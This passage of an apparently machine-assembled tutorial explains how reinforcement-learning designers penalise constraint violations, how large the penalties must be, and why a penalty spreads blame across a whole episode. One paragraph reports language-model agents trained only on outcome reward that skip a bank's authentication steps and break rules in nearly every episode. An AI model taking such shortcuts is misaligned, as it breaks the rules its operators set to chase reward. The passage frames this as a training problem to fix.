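# Penalties for constraint violations in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and the credit-assignment problem they create

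## Hard constraints, penalties and policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. Many tasks also have a rule that the program must not break. For example, a walking robot must not fall over, and a delivery van must not reach a shop after closing time. One way to teach such a rule is to subtract a large amount M, the *penalty*, from the reward whenever the program breaks it. Training then goes on as before, because the rule is now part of the reward.

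Penalizing constraint violations takes a few lines of code and is often the first thing people try. But the penalty reaches the learner as one term in a sum over many decisions, so it does not by itself show which decision was at fault. Working out which actions caused a given reward or penalty is the problem of *credit assignment*.

### States, actions and returns

At each step the learner observes a *state*, a description of its current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

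The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ and has trainable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. The learner samples its actions from these probabilities, so it sometimes tries actions that currently have low probability. The goal of training is to find parameters with a high expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is an episode and $R(\tau)$ is its return.

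### Every episode, or only on average

A *hard constraint* is a rule that must hold in every episode. An episode is *feasible* if it breaks no constraint, and a policy is feasible if it produces only feasible episodes.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning works with a weaker requirement, the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, the cost is zero or positive, and the problem is

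$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d,$$

where C(τ) is the total cost of an episode and d is a budget. The limit binds the average only. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. With a budget of 25 it passes easily, since its mean cost is 10, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They found the same pattern in a trained system. On a simulated navigation task, constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for such problems, reached a mean cost of 19 while the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. The other four algorithms they ran on that task exceeded the budget even on average.

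*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a smaller example that can be worked out by hand. The learner can go left any number of times, each time gaining one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage. Going right stops both. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both earn 5 on average, but under the second policy the chance of more than five units of damage is (5/6)⁶, or about one episode in three. That difference matters a good deal for a chemical plant with an unsafe temperature zone, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that the expected-cost formulation does not forbid individual violations.

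In its strict version, as formulated in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the constraint requires the total cost to stay under a threshold with probability 1. The strict and average versions are equivalent when the budget is zero, because costs cannot be negative, so their mean is zero only if violations have probability zero. In *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024) state their hard constraints as a constrained Markov decision process with a tolerance of 0.

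### Why people reach for a penalty

Penalties are attractive in robotics because failures are easy to detect but hard to describe in advance. Nobody could list all the joint movements that lead to a fall, but a penalty only requires the simulator to detect the fall. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) trained humanoid robots in simulation to walk at a commanded speed over rough ground. The reward for matching that speed is at most 1 per step, and the penalty for an episode that ends in failure is 200. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so one failure cancels the reward from four seconds of perfect speed tracking.

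Someone has to choose the size of each penalty. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) describes the usual reward for legged robots as a weighted task reward minus a weighted sum of penalties, with weights that designers often fix before training. One such reward had 16 terms with 11 different values, and changing a single setting can require four more training runs. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids, warns that the penalty for ending an episode early needs tuning for each task and can stop working as training progresses.

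Learned route planners normally enforce constraints by *action masking*, an alternative to penalties in which the software sets the probability of every forbidden stop to zero before the planner draws the next one. This is hard to do exactly when a single vehicle must visit every customer once, each within a time window, because whether a stop is safe depends on everything that comes after it. Bi and colleagues give an example with four stops, whose windows are [0, 7], [1, 4], [2, 4] and [2, 6]. After the first two stops, both of the others are still open. If the vehicle then goes to the fourth, the third closes before it can get there, and no later choice repairs the route. Ruling out every such mistake exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly on all large problems. Bi and colleagues therefore combine a partial mask, which looks one step ahead, with a penalty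 made up of the total lateness, at a fixed weight, and the number of late stops.

*SVRPBench* (2025), a routing benchmark with random delays, uses a blunter penalty. Its reward is the negative of the distance travelled, minus a large constant for each late arrival. *Vehicle-as-Prompt* (2026) states that constant penalties for infeasible routes can often make the gradients unstable, and instead uses a penalty that depends on which customers the vehicles have failed to reach.

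Language-model agents present a different difficulty, because without a penalty the training signal may not reflect the rules at all. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers an agent that telephones a bank to settle a billing dispute. The reward depends on whether the dispute is settled, so calling outside business hours or skipping the bank's authentication steps does not lower it, and often raises it because shortcuts save time. In the paper's test tasks, which imitate system administration and customer service, agents trained on the outcome alone broke the rules in nearly every episode. Software can easily check each action against rules of this kind, for example by using the recorded time of a call, so adding the penalty takes little extra work.

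### Where the idea comes from

Penalties are much older than policy gradients. Richard Courant described an early version in 1943, in a paper on equilibrium and vibration, and penalty methods are now a standard tool of numerical optimisation. To minimise f(x) subject to a constraint, one minimises f(x) + p·c(x), where c(x) is zero if the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation. One then raises p, perhaps tenfold, and solves again, starting from the previous solution.

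Suppose we want to minimize f(x) = x² subject to x ≥ 1, and we replace the constraint with a penalty of p(1 − x)² when x falls below 1. The minimum is then at x = p/(1 + p), which is 0.5 for p = 1, 0.91 for p = 10 and 0.99 for p = 100. It approaches 1 as p grows but never reaches it. Increasing p also makes the problem more numerically sensitive, so solvers slow down or lose accuracy.

Practice in reinforcement learning often departs from this scheme. Designers commonly fix M before training starts, although some methods use a *multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises and falls with the measured violations. The penalty is also frequently flat: a fall costs 200 however narrowly the robot failed to stay up. In the example with x², a flat penalty would be useless to any method that follows slopes, since moving x from 0.5 to 0.6 would leave the charge unchanged. Policy gradients get round this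 because they adjust probabilities. If the environment charges M once in each violating episode, then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}(\tau)] - M \cdot \Pr(\text{violation}),$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the return before the penalty. The probability of a violation changes smoothly with θ even though the penalty itself jumps from 0 to M. How large M must be before every optimal policy avoids violations, the *penalty threshold*, depends on what the task pays for breaking the rule.

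### The policy-gradient update

The learner cannot compute the slope of J directly, because it does not know how the environment behaves. It has to estimate the slope from sampled episodes. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic method, which he named REINFORCE. Run an episode. For every action in it, find the change in θ that would make that action more likely. Multiply these changes by the return, add them up, and take a small step in the resulting direction. As a formula, the policy gradient is

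$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, derives the policy gradient starting from the probability of a whole episode. That probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's parameters θ. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled episodes without a model of the environment.

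For example, suppose the learner has two actions and takes the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function. Williams shows that the gradient of the log-probability is then y − p, where y is 1 if the learner took the first action and 0 if it took the second. At p = 0.5, the gradient is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The update multiplies this gradient by the return, so a positive return makes the action just taken more likely and a negative return makes it less likely.

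Williams also treated episodes with a single reward at the end. The update then scales every step's contribution by that reward, regardless of which step earned it. The reward itself doesn't identify the step responsible. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) make this point in *TraCeS* about safety labels for whole episodes. Such a label records that a violation occurred, but not when it occurred or which behaviour caused it.

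The REINFORCE update points along the true gradient when averaged over enough episodes, but any single estimate can be far off. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this noise as the central difficulty of the approach. The standard remedies keep the log-probability gradient and change the factor that multiplies it.

The first remedy is the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards from step t onwards. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so dropping those rewards removes noise without changing the average update.

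A *baseline* is a reference value that the learner subtracts from the return. Suppose two episodes return 100 and 102. Plain REINFORCE makes the actions in both more likely and weights them almost equally. With a baseline of 101, the update makes the first episode's actions less likely and the second's more likely. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because the action probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the policy.

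Subtracting the baseline leaves the *advantage*, which is how much better an action or episode did than the baseline. The baseline often comes from a *critic*, a second model that the learner trains to predict the expected return from a state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the critic as a learned, less noisy substitute for the sampled return-to-go. But wherever the update relies on the critic's predictions instead of sampled rewards, errors in the predictions become errors in the update.

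*Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, is the most widely used method with a critic in legged robotics. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of episodes and limits how far they can carry the policy. For each action it computes the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one, and then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

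where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ within the stated band. With ε = 0.2, the value Sabatini and colleagues used, an action with a positive advantage gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and an action with a negative advantage loses nothing further once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The next batch starts afresh from the new policy.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) as a way to avoid training a critic, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The learner attempts the same task several times, and the group's mean return serves as the baseline. The *group-relative advantage* of an episode is its return minus this mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.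 In the basic form of GRPO, every action in an episode receives the same advantage. If all attempts earn the same return, every advantage is zero and, as Li and Shi stress, the group produces no update.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lines up several of these methods by the factor that multiplies the log-probability gradient. With GRPO added, the list looks like this:

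| Method | Factor for the action at step t |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, full return | R(τ) |
| REINFORCE, return-to-go | sum of rewards from step t onwards |
| REINFORCE with baseline | return-to-go minus the baseline |
| PPO | advantage estimated with a critic, with a limit on the change in probability |
| GRPO | the episode's return relative to its group, with the same limit |

### A ten-step example

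A task small enough for exact arithmetic shows what a penalty does to these updates. The learner goes through ten steps. At each step it takes either a shortcut, with reward 1, or a detour, with reward 0. A shortcut at step 4 breaks a hard constraint. It still earns its reward of 1, but the environment charges M for it. Shortcuts at the other nine steps break nothing. There is no discounting, so the return is

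$$R = (\text{number of shortcuts}) - M \cdot [\text{shortcut at step 4}],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the learner took the shortcut at step 4 and 0 otherwise. The return is the same whether the charge arrives at step 4 or at the end of the episode.

The state is only the step number, so the policy's choices cannot depend on earlier ones. Each step t has its own parameter θ_t, and the probability of taking the shortcut there is the logistic function of θ_t. All ten parameters start at 0, so each shortcut initially has probability 1/2. The best feasible policy takes the detour at step 4 and the shortcut everywhere else, for a return of 9.

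## How large the penalty must be

In the ten-step example, only the choice at step 4 depends on M. The shortcut there is worth 1 − M and the detour is worth 0. The optimal policy breaks the rule when M is below 1, both choices do equally well when M is exactly 1, and every optimal policy takes the detour when M is above 1. The penalty threshold is therefore 1, and M = 1.5 has the same optimal policy as M = 1,000.

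The same comparison works for any task without randomness or discounting in which the environment subtracts M once per violating episode. M must exceed the best task return of any violating episode minus the best return of any feasible one, which is 10 − 9 = 1 in the example. Designers rarely know the best feasible return, but they can use the return of any known feasible episode instead, though a lower return requires a larger M. A designer who knew only that taking ten detours is feasible, with a return of 0, would set M above 10.

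All of this assumes that a feasible policy exists. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on distilling reasoning into language models under a worst-case constraint, proves that an ever-growing penalty enforces the constraint in the limit if some feasible policy has a finite expected return. If no such policy exists, every policy's return falls without bound and the penalty no longer separates good policies from bad ones. In practice, the paper sets the cost limit based on the costs of correct answers that an imitation-trained model already produces, so that most of those answers are feasible from the start.

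### Delayed failure

The *point of no return* is the step after which a violation can no longer be avoided, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. A learner past that point can keep collecting reward until the violation happens, so the penalty must outweigh that reward too.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large the penalty must be in this situation. They assume that the environment has no randomness and that the system cannot leave a failure state once it enters one. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. From every other state failure is certain, and their theorem also assumes that it happens within some fixed number of steps, T_f.

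The argument compares leaving the kernel with staying in it. Once the learner has left, it pays M within T_f steps. Discounting shrinks that charge, but never below γ^(T_f)·M. Before failing, the learner can collect at most the highest reward available in doomed states at every step. This puts a ceiling on the value of any doomed state, and the ceiling falls steadily as M grows. The value of staying inside the kernel has a floor that does not depend on M, because a safe policy never pays the penalty. At some finite M the ceiling drops below the floor, and from then on no optimal policy leaves the kernel. In discrete time, any M above the following value is enough:

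$$M^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\, r_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{r_{\text{leave}}-r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} \;-\; V_{\min} \right].$$

Here r_doomed is the highest reward in any doomed state, r_leave is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does. V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel. The formula compares the best doomed state with the worst viable one, even if they are far apart, so the true threshold is often lower.

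The leading factor 1/γ^(T_f) dominates when the delay before failure is long. At γ = 0.99, it is about 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps and 152 for 500 steps. At γ = 0.9, it is about 37,600 for 100 steps, because that discount factor gives almost no weight to anything so far ahead.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reached a simpler bound that needs only the range of the rewards and the delay. They charge an amount C at every step after a failure, forever, and suppose that failure follows a bad action within H steps. The bad action then earns at most r_max for H steps and −C ever after, whereas staying safe earns at least r_min at every step. Safe actions come out ahead if

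$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

A penalty of C at every step forever has the same discounted total as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), so the two results can be compared directly. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and sets V_min to 0, the worst case.

| γ | Delay in steps | 1/γ^delay | Massiani and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues, as a single charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
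| 0.99 | 10 | 1.1 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.7 | 177 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 152 | 15,300 | 15,100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 418,000 | 376,000 |

The remaining differences come from how the two papers count steps. Thomas and colleagues built their bound into a learning algorithm that recomputes C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The algorithm plans ten steps ahead with a learned model of the environment. On four simulated robots, it matched or exceeded the returns of several safe model-free methods, with far fewer violations.

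An example from Massiani and colleagues shows how the delay and the discounting interact. A robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but if it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit per unit of time while it falls. Rewards are discounted by e^(−t/τ), so τ is the learner's horizon. With τ = 1, a shelf of length 1 and a speed of 0.2, their formula gives a threshold penalty of 4.4 when the fall takes one unit of time and 39 when it takes three. For the one-unit fall, shortening the horizon to τ = 0.2 raises the threshold to 59. Lengthening it to τ = 2 lowers the threshold slightly, to 4.3, but at τ = 10 the threshold is 5.4, because the reward lost on the way to the far end then counts for more.

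Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that when one state that makes a violation unavoidable leads to another, the penalty be applied at the earlier one. A delivery planner, for instance, could apply the penalty for a late arrival as soon as the vehicle can no longer reach the customer in time. This brings the delay before the penalty close to zero, which removes most of the exponential factor.

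### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

Massiani and colleagues prove that for every penalty M above the threshold M*, the optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and are also optimal for the original constrained problem. The designer therefore only needs to choose an M larger than M*. Starting inside the viability kernel, these policies never incur the penalty, so raising M further does not change their return. It only lowers the value of states outside the kernel.

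This result concerns exact optima, which a learner may never get near. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty C by hand, larger values gave substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. A large penalty M also adds noise to the policy gradient. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest penalty that is large enough to work best in practice, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a neural network represents the values. Changing the network's output for doomed states can also change its output for safe ones, which breaks the separation that the proof relies on.

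The size of the penalty needed depends heavily on the ordinary reward. In another example from the same paper, a thruster moves a satellite towards and away from a planet, with γ = 0.6, and the satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the target position with zero velocity and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty works, because a satellite that fails never collects the reward. A reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect it even when moving too fast to be saved. A reward that instead discouraged high speed and thruster use required 136, because it made some safe states unattractive. Rewards of about 1 per step can therefore require penalties a hundred times larger, and redesigning the reward may be easier than finding the right M.

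### Random environments

The comparison changes when an action only makes a violation more likely. Suppose a change of policy raises the expected task return by g and the probability of a violation by e. The expected return after penalties changes by

$$g - eM,$$

so the change pays whenever g exceeds e times M. Take the failure penalty of 200 from the humanoid study by Sabatini and colleagues, and leave discounting aside. A gait that adds one percentage point to the risk of a fall costs 2 in expected penalties. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the faster gait needs to earn only 0.002 more per step to be worth it. A penalty that cancels four seconds of perfect walking sounds severe, and it still buys very little caution about small risks.

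To rule out every such trade, M must exceed g/e for every policy change that raises the expected reward by g and the probability of a violation by e. In the ten-step example this ratio is always 1, because raising the probability of the forbidden shortcut by e also raises the expected reward by e. In some other tasks the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the learner picks a speed x between 0 and 1, earns x, and violates the constraint with probability x². The expected return is x − Mx², which is highest at x = 1/(2M). At M = 10 the best speed is 0.05, with a violation risk of 0.25 per cent. Raising M shrinks the risk but never removes it, even though a speed of 0 carries no risk. This cannot happen with finitely many states and actions, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

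In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random environments, but it fails as written. They call an action safe if its lowest achievable violation risk is below p, and they assume that any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The required penalty then has the denominator qγ^H − p, which must be positive. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so the denominator cannot be positive and no positive penalty satisfies their inequality. The approach can work only if unsafe actions are clearly riskier than safe ones.

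Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, start from a definition that suits randomness better. A policy counts as safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, even if that is above zero. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the learner reaches either a safe goal or an unsafe state, and ask what reward to attach to the unsafe state. Their answer, the *Minmax penalty*, is

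$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish, from any starting state, so it limits how much reward can be at stake. The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If switching policies barely changes the risk, the penalty must be large for that small change to outweigh a difference in reward. This is the ratio g/e again, with g at most D times the reward range and e at least C. Read literally, the definition gives C = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, as two routes around the same obstacle may be, so the comparison has to leave out pairs with the same risk.

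Their smallest example is a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads towards the goal via an intermediate state, and the other leads straight into the unsafe state. With probability p, the chosen action has the other one's effect. Each attempt to leave the intermediate state also fails with probability p. Every step gives a reward of −1. If p = 0, reaching the goal takes two steps, for a return of −2. The learner therefore prefers the unsafe state if entering it gives a reward of only −1. It prefers the goal if that reward is below −2, which is also the value the Minmax formula gives.

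*ROSARL* claims in part (i) of its theorem that any reward below the Minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and in part (ii) that any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. Part (ii) fails in the paper's own example. At p = 0.25 the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 0.5, so the Minmax penalty is −4. If entering the unsafe state yields −3 instead, the optimal policy is still safe, although −3 is above −4. The route through the intermediate state takes 1 + 1/0.75 = 2.33 steps on average, so the action towards the goal is worth 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × (−2.33) = −2.5, and the other action is worth 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × (−2.33) = −2.83. The true threshold here is −2.33. The gap is wider when a safe goal gives more reward than the unsafe state, since the learner may then need no penalty. Like the formulas for environments without randomness, the Minmax penalty is sufficient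 but not always necessary.

*ROSARL* also measures how much an oversized penalty slows learning. In a small gridworld, the learner must get around a wall to a goal with a reward of 1 without stepping into lava. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaces the one the learner chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. Weak penalties produced policies that ended up in the lava, while strong penalties slowed convergence.

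Computing D and C exactly requires knowing how every policy behaves, so the learner instead tracks the lowest and highest values its critic has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This drops C from the formula, which is justified only if the environment has no randomness. Otherwise the estimate has to grow through repeated failures, and in the gridworld it did grow as random moves became more frequent. On a simulated navigation task, the method failed far less often than three standard algorithms, two of them constrained, but it also earned less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, makes this rule its main method and notes that it needs no tuning.

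### When some risk is allowed

Massiani and colleagues use a two-action example to show that a moderate penalty does not work for a moderate requirement, such as at most one violation in a hundred episodes. One action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns 1 and leads to failure. The policy picks the second action with probability θ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.1, the expected reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. If the permitted risk is 0.01, the best policy has θ = 0.1. Subtracting a penalty of p times the risk gives an objective of 0.1θ(1 − p), which is highest at θ = 1 when p < 1, at θ = 0 when p > 1, and equal for every θ when p = 1, so no penalty makes θ = 0.1 the unique optimum.

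Now replace the limit with a penalty M. The learner maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1M).$$

No fixed penalty M makes θ = 0.1 the only optimum. If M is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, which always fails. If M is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, which uses none of the permitted risk. At M = 10 the expression is zero for every θ, so the desired policy is optimal, but so is one that always fails.

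Duality theory guarantees that at some penalty, here 10, the constrained solution is among the optimal ones, but the learner may still find a different one. A limit of zero avoids this problem because the best policy can then be deterministic, staying in the viability kernel and maximising reward there. For an intermediate limit, the weight on violations has to respond to the measured violation rate, as a multiplier does.

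Some training methods also make a policy random on purpose. They add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, to keep the learner exploring. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a follow-up to the work on safe value functions, shows that this bonus competes with the penalty. Any fixed penalty loses out once the weight of the bonus, called the temperature, is high enough. The ten-step example gives the exact trade. With temperature α, the best probability of the forbidden shortcut is

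$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(M-1)/\alpha}}.$$

When α = 1, a penalty of M = 2 is twice the threshold, but the optimal policy still breaks the rule in 27 per cent of episodes. Reducing that to 1 per cent requires M = 1 + 4.6α, which is 5.6 when α = 1 and 1.46 when α = 0.1.

### Ending the episode as a penalty

Many simulators end an episode as soon as the robot falls. If ordinary rewards are positive, this already acts as a penalty, because the learner loses all later reward. The penalty grows automatically as the learner improves. Suppose the ten-step task ended after a forbidden shortcut, with no explicit penalty. The learner would keep the reward of 1 for the shortcut but lose the reward from steps 5 to 10. That loss is 3 under the initial policy, which takes each shortcut half the time, and 6 once the policy takes every later shortcut.

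The penalty implied by ending the episode also depends on when the violation happens. If the forbidden shortcut were at step 10, ending the episode would forfeit no reward, and the optimal policy would break the rule. At step 9, the implied penalty would be at most 1, which would only make breaking the rule as good as obeying it. Designers therefore often combine termination with an explicit penalty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each safe step, and an unsafe step ends the episode with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ). This penalty, which is 100 at γ = 0.99, equals the discounted return from staying safe forever.

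Always ending the episode is too blunt for a robot with dozens of limits on torque, speed and contact force, since an untrained robot exceeds some of them at nearly every step. *Constraints as Terminations*, the method that *CaT* (2024) introduced for legged robots, makes the ending graded. Each step has a termination probability δ, and the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\prod_{k\le t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_k)\Big)\, r_t\right], \qquad \delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

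Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and c_i^max is a running estimate of the largest recent excess. The cap p_i^max equals 1 for hard constraints and is lower for soft ones. In simulation, the robot can continue after a violation, but all its reward from that step on is multiplied by 1 − δ. If the remaining reward is 40, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces it by 10. Algorithms such as PPO need almost no changes. In the original experiments, learning failed completely when every constraint was hard. With the graded version, the robot tracked its commands and kept to its torque limits better than with a competing constrained method.

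In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues used the method to limit the force of a robot's feet on the ground. They left the cap at zero early in training and raised it to 0.1 or 0.2 towards the end. For a simulated humanoid, the share of time over the limit dropped from 0.72 to 0.02 per cent. Falls, which the constraint did not cover, rose from 1 to 14 in 4,096 episodes. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method.

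The running estimate c_i^max can weaken a constraint without anyone noticing. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated spacecraft that approaches a piece of debris and then has to hold still while gripping it. The speed limit for gripping was 0.01 metres per second. During the approach the craft exceeded it by about 0.09, and this excess set the scale for the penalty. A drift of 0.01 over the limit during the grip then counted as only a ninth of the worst case, which gave δ ≈ 0.03. The paper splits the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact and has its own scale. It also doubles the cap on δ for the tight limit to 0.5. With both changes, the same drift gave δ ≈ 0.5.

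Under this scheme, a learner can still gain by violating a hard constraint, because it keeps the reward it earned before the violation. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, describe soft constraints as strong preferences, for which some remaining violations are to be expected. They hold that a hard constraint allows no trade-off, because any violation removes all later reward. With γ = 0.9, however, a robot that walks safely forever and earns 1 per step has a discounted return of 10, while one that sprints for 20 steps, earns 2 per step and then falls has a return of 17.6. The learner therefore favors the sprint, for the same reason that a short horizon required a large M in the formulas above.

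Termination encourages violations when ordinary rewards are negative. If every step has a reward of −1, the shortest episode has the highest return, so a violation that ends the episode early raises the return. This is why the learner on the four-state chain prefers the unsafe state when the penalty for entering it is no larger than for any other step. Robot rewards can turn negative less visibly, because designers subtract penalties for energy use and jerky motion. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for energy, its total is −2. A violation multiplies that total by 1 − δ, which brings it closer to zero and so improves the score. The lunar study points out that hard braking or a sudden lunge tends to exceed torque limits and use a lot of energy at once, so the scheme reduces the energy penalty when it is most needed. The study therefore makes every term non-negative. It replaces each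 penalty on a quantity ψ with a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale, so the reward falls toward zero as energy use rises.

*SoloParkour* (2024), which trained a four-legged robot to get over obstacles, uses a simpler fix. It adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and raises any total below zero to zero. As a side effect, all behaviours that would have scored below zero get the same score.

### Choosing a first value of M

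The formulas need quantities that designers seldom know exactly, but rough values are enough for a starting point.

1. Find at least one feasible episode, from a simple hand-written controller if necessary, and record its return. If nobody can produce one, the constraint or the task has to change before the penalty matters.
2. Estimate the highest task return that an episode could reach by ignoring the rule. Without discounting or randomness, M should exceed this estimate minus the feasible return.
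3. With discounting, estimate the longest delay H between the point of no return and the charge. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the bound of Thomas and colleagues becomes M > r_max(γ^(−H) − 1)/(1 − γ). If the result is enormous, charge the penalty earlier.
4. If violations are partly a matter of chance, decide on the smallest increase in risk e that is worth preventing and estimate the largest gain g it could bring. M should also exceed g/e.
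5. If training includes an entropy bonus, raise M in proportion to the temperature.
6. If a violation also ends the episode, check that ordinary rewards are never negative. Termination then adds to the penalty, but not by a reliable amount late in an episode.
7. Take the largest value from steps 2 to 4, with any increase from step 5, and train with a few values around it, for example a third of it and three times as much.

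The last step matters because the best penalty size varies between tasks in ways the theory does not capture. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) penalises a learner whenever a safeguard corrects its action. All the penalty weights tested worked on a pendulum, but only the higher ones worked on a simulated quadrotor. On a navigation task with an obstacle between start and goal, training converged best with a low weight.

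The humanoid's failure penalty of 200 satisfies the bound in step 3 for delays of up to 109 time steps, or about 2.2 seconds at 0.02 seconds per time step. This assumes γ = 0.99 and counts only the reward for matching the commanded speed, which is at most 1 per time step. Most falls take less than 2.2 seconds, so 200 is enough to stop the robot from walking into a certain fall to collect reward. For small risks, step 4 is stricter. To deter a gait that gains 10 over an episode and adds one percentage point to the risk of falling, M would have to exceed 1,000.

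## How a penalised episode changes the policy, and why blame spreads

In the ten-step example, we now set M to 10 and have the environment apply the penalty at the end of the episode. At the start of training, the policy takes each shortcut with probability 1/2. The nine permitted shortcuts contribute 4.5 to the mean return and the forbidden one contributes 0.5 × (1 − 10) = −4.5, so the mean return is 0. We use this mean as the baseline.

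Suppose the first episode has shortcuts at steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 and detours elsewhere. Its return is 5 − 10 = −5, so its advantage is also −5. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for each shortcut and −0.5 for each detour, and the update multiplies all ten gradients by −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the action taken drops from 50 to 44 per cent at every step. That change is right at step 4 but wrong at steps 1, 2, 6 and 9, where the shortcuts earned reward and caused no violation. The five detours also become less likely, which happens to be an improvement, but the update would have lowered their probability even if they had been the best actions available.

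*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the first action alone decides the return, so all later actions deserve equal credit, whichever actions are chosen. Similarly, only step 4 affects the penalty in the ten-step task, but a single REINFORCE update still weights all ten steps by the same number.

### Why the average update is still right

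The nine steps other than step 4 don't cause the violation. Because the policy chooses each action independently, a shortcut at any of these steps appears in half of the violating episodes and half of the feasible ones. The penalty lowers that shortcut's probability in the violating episodes, the baseline raises it in the feasible ones, and the two effects cancel, leaving only the effect of the shortcut's own reward.

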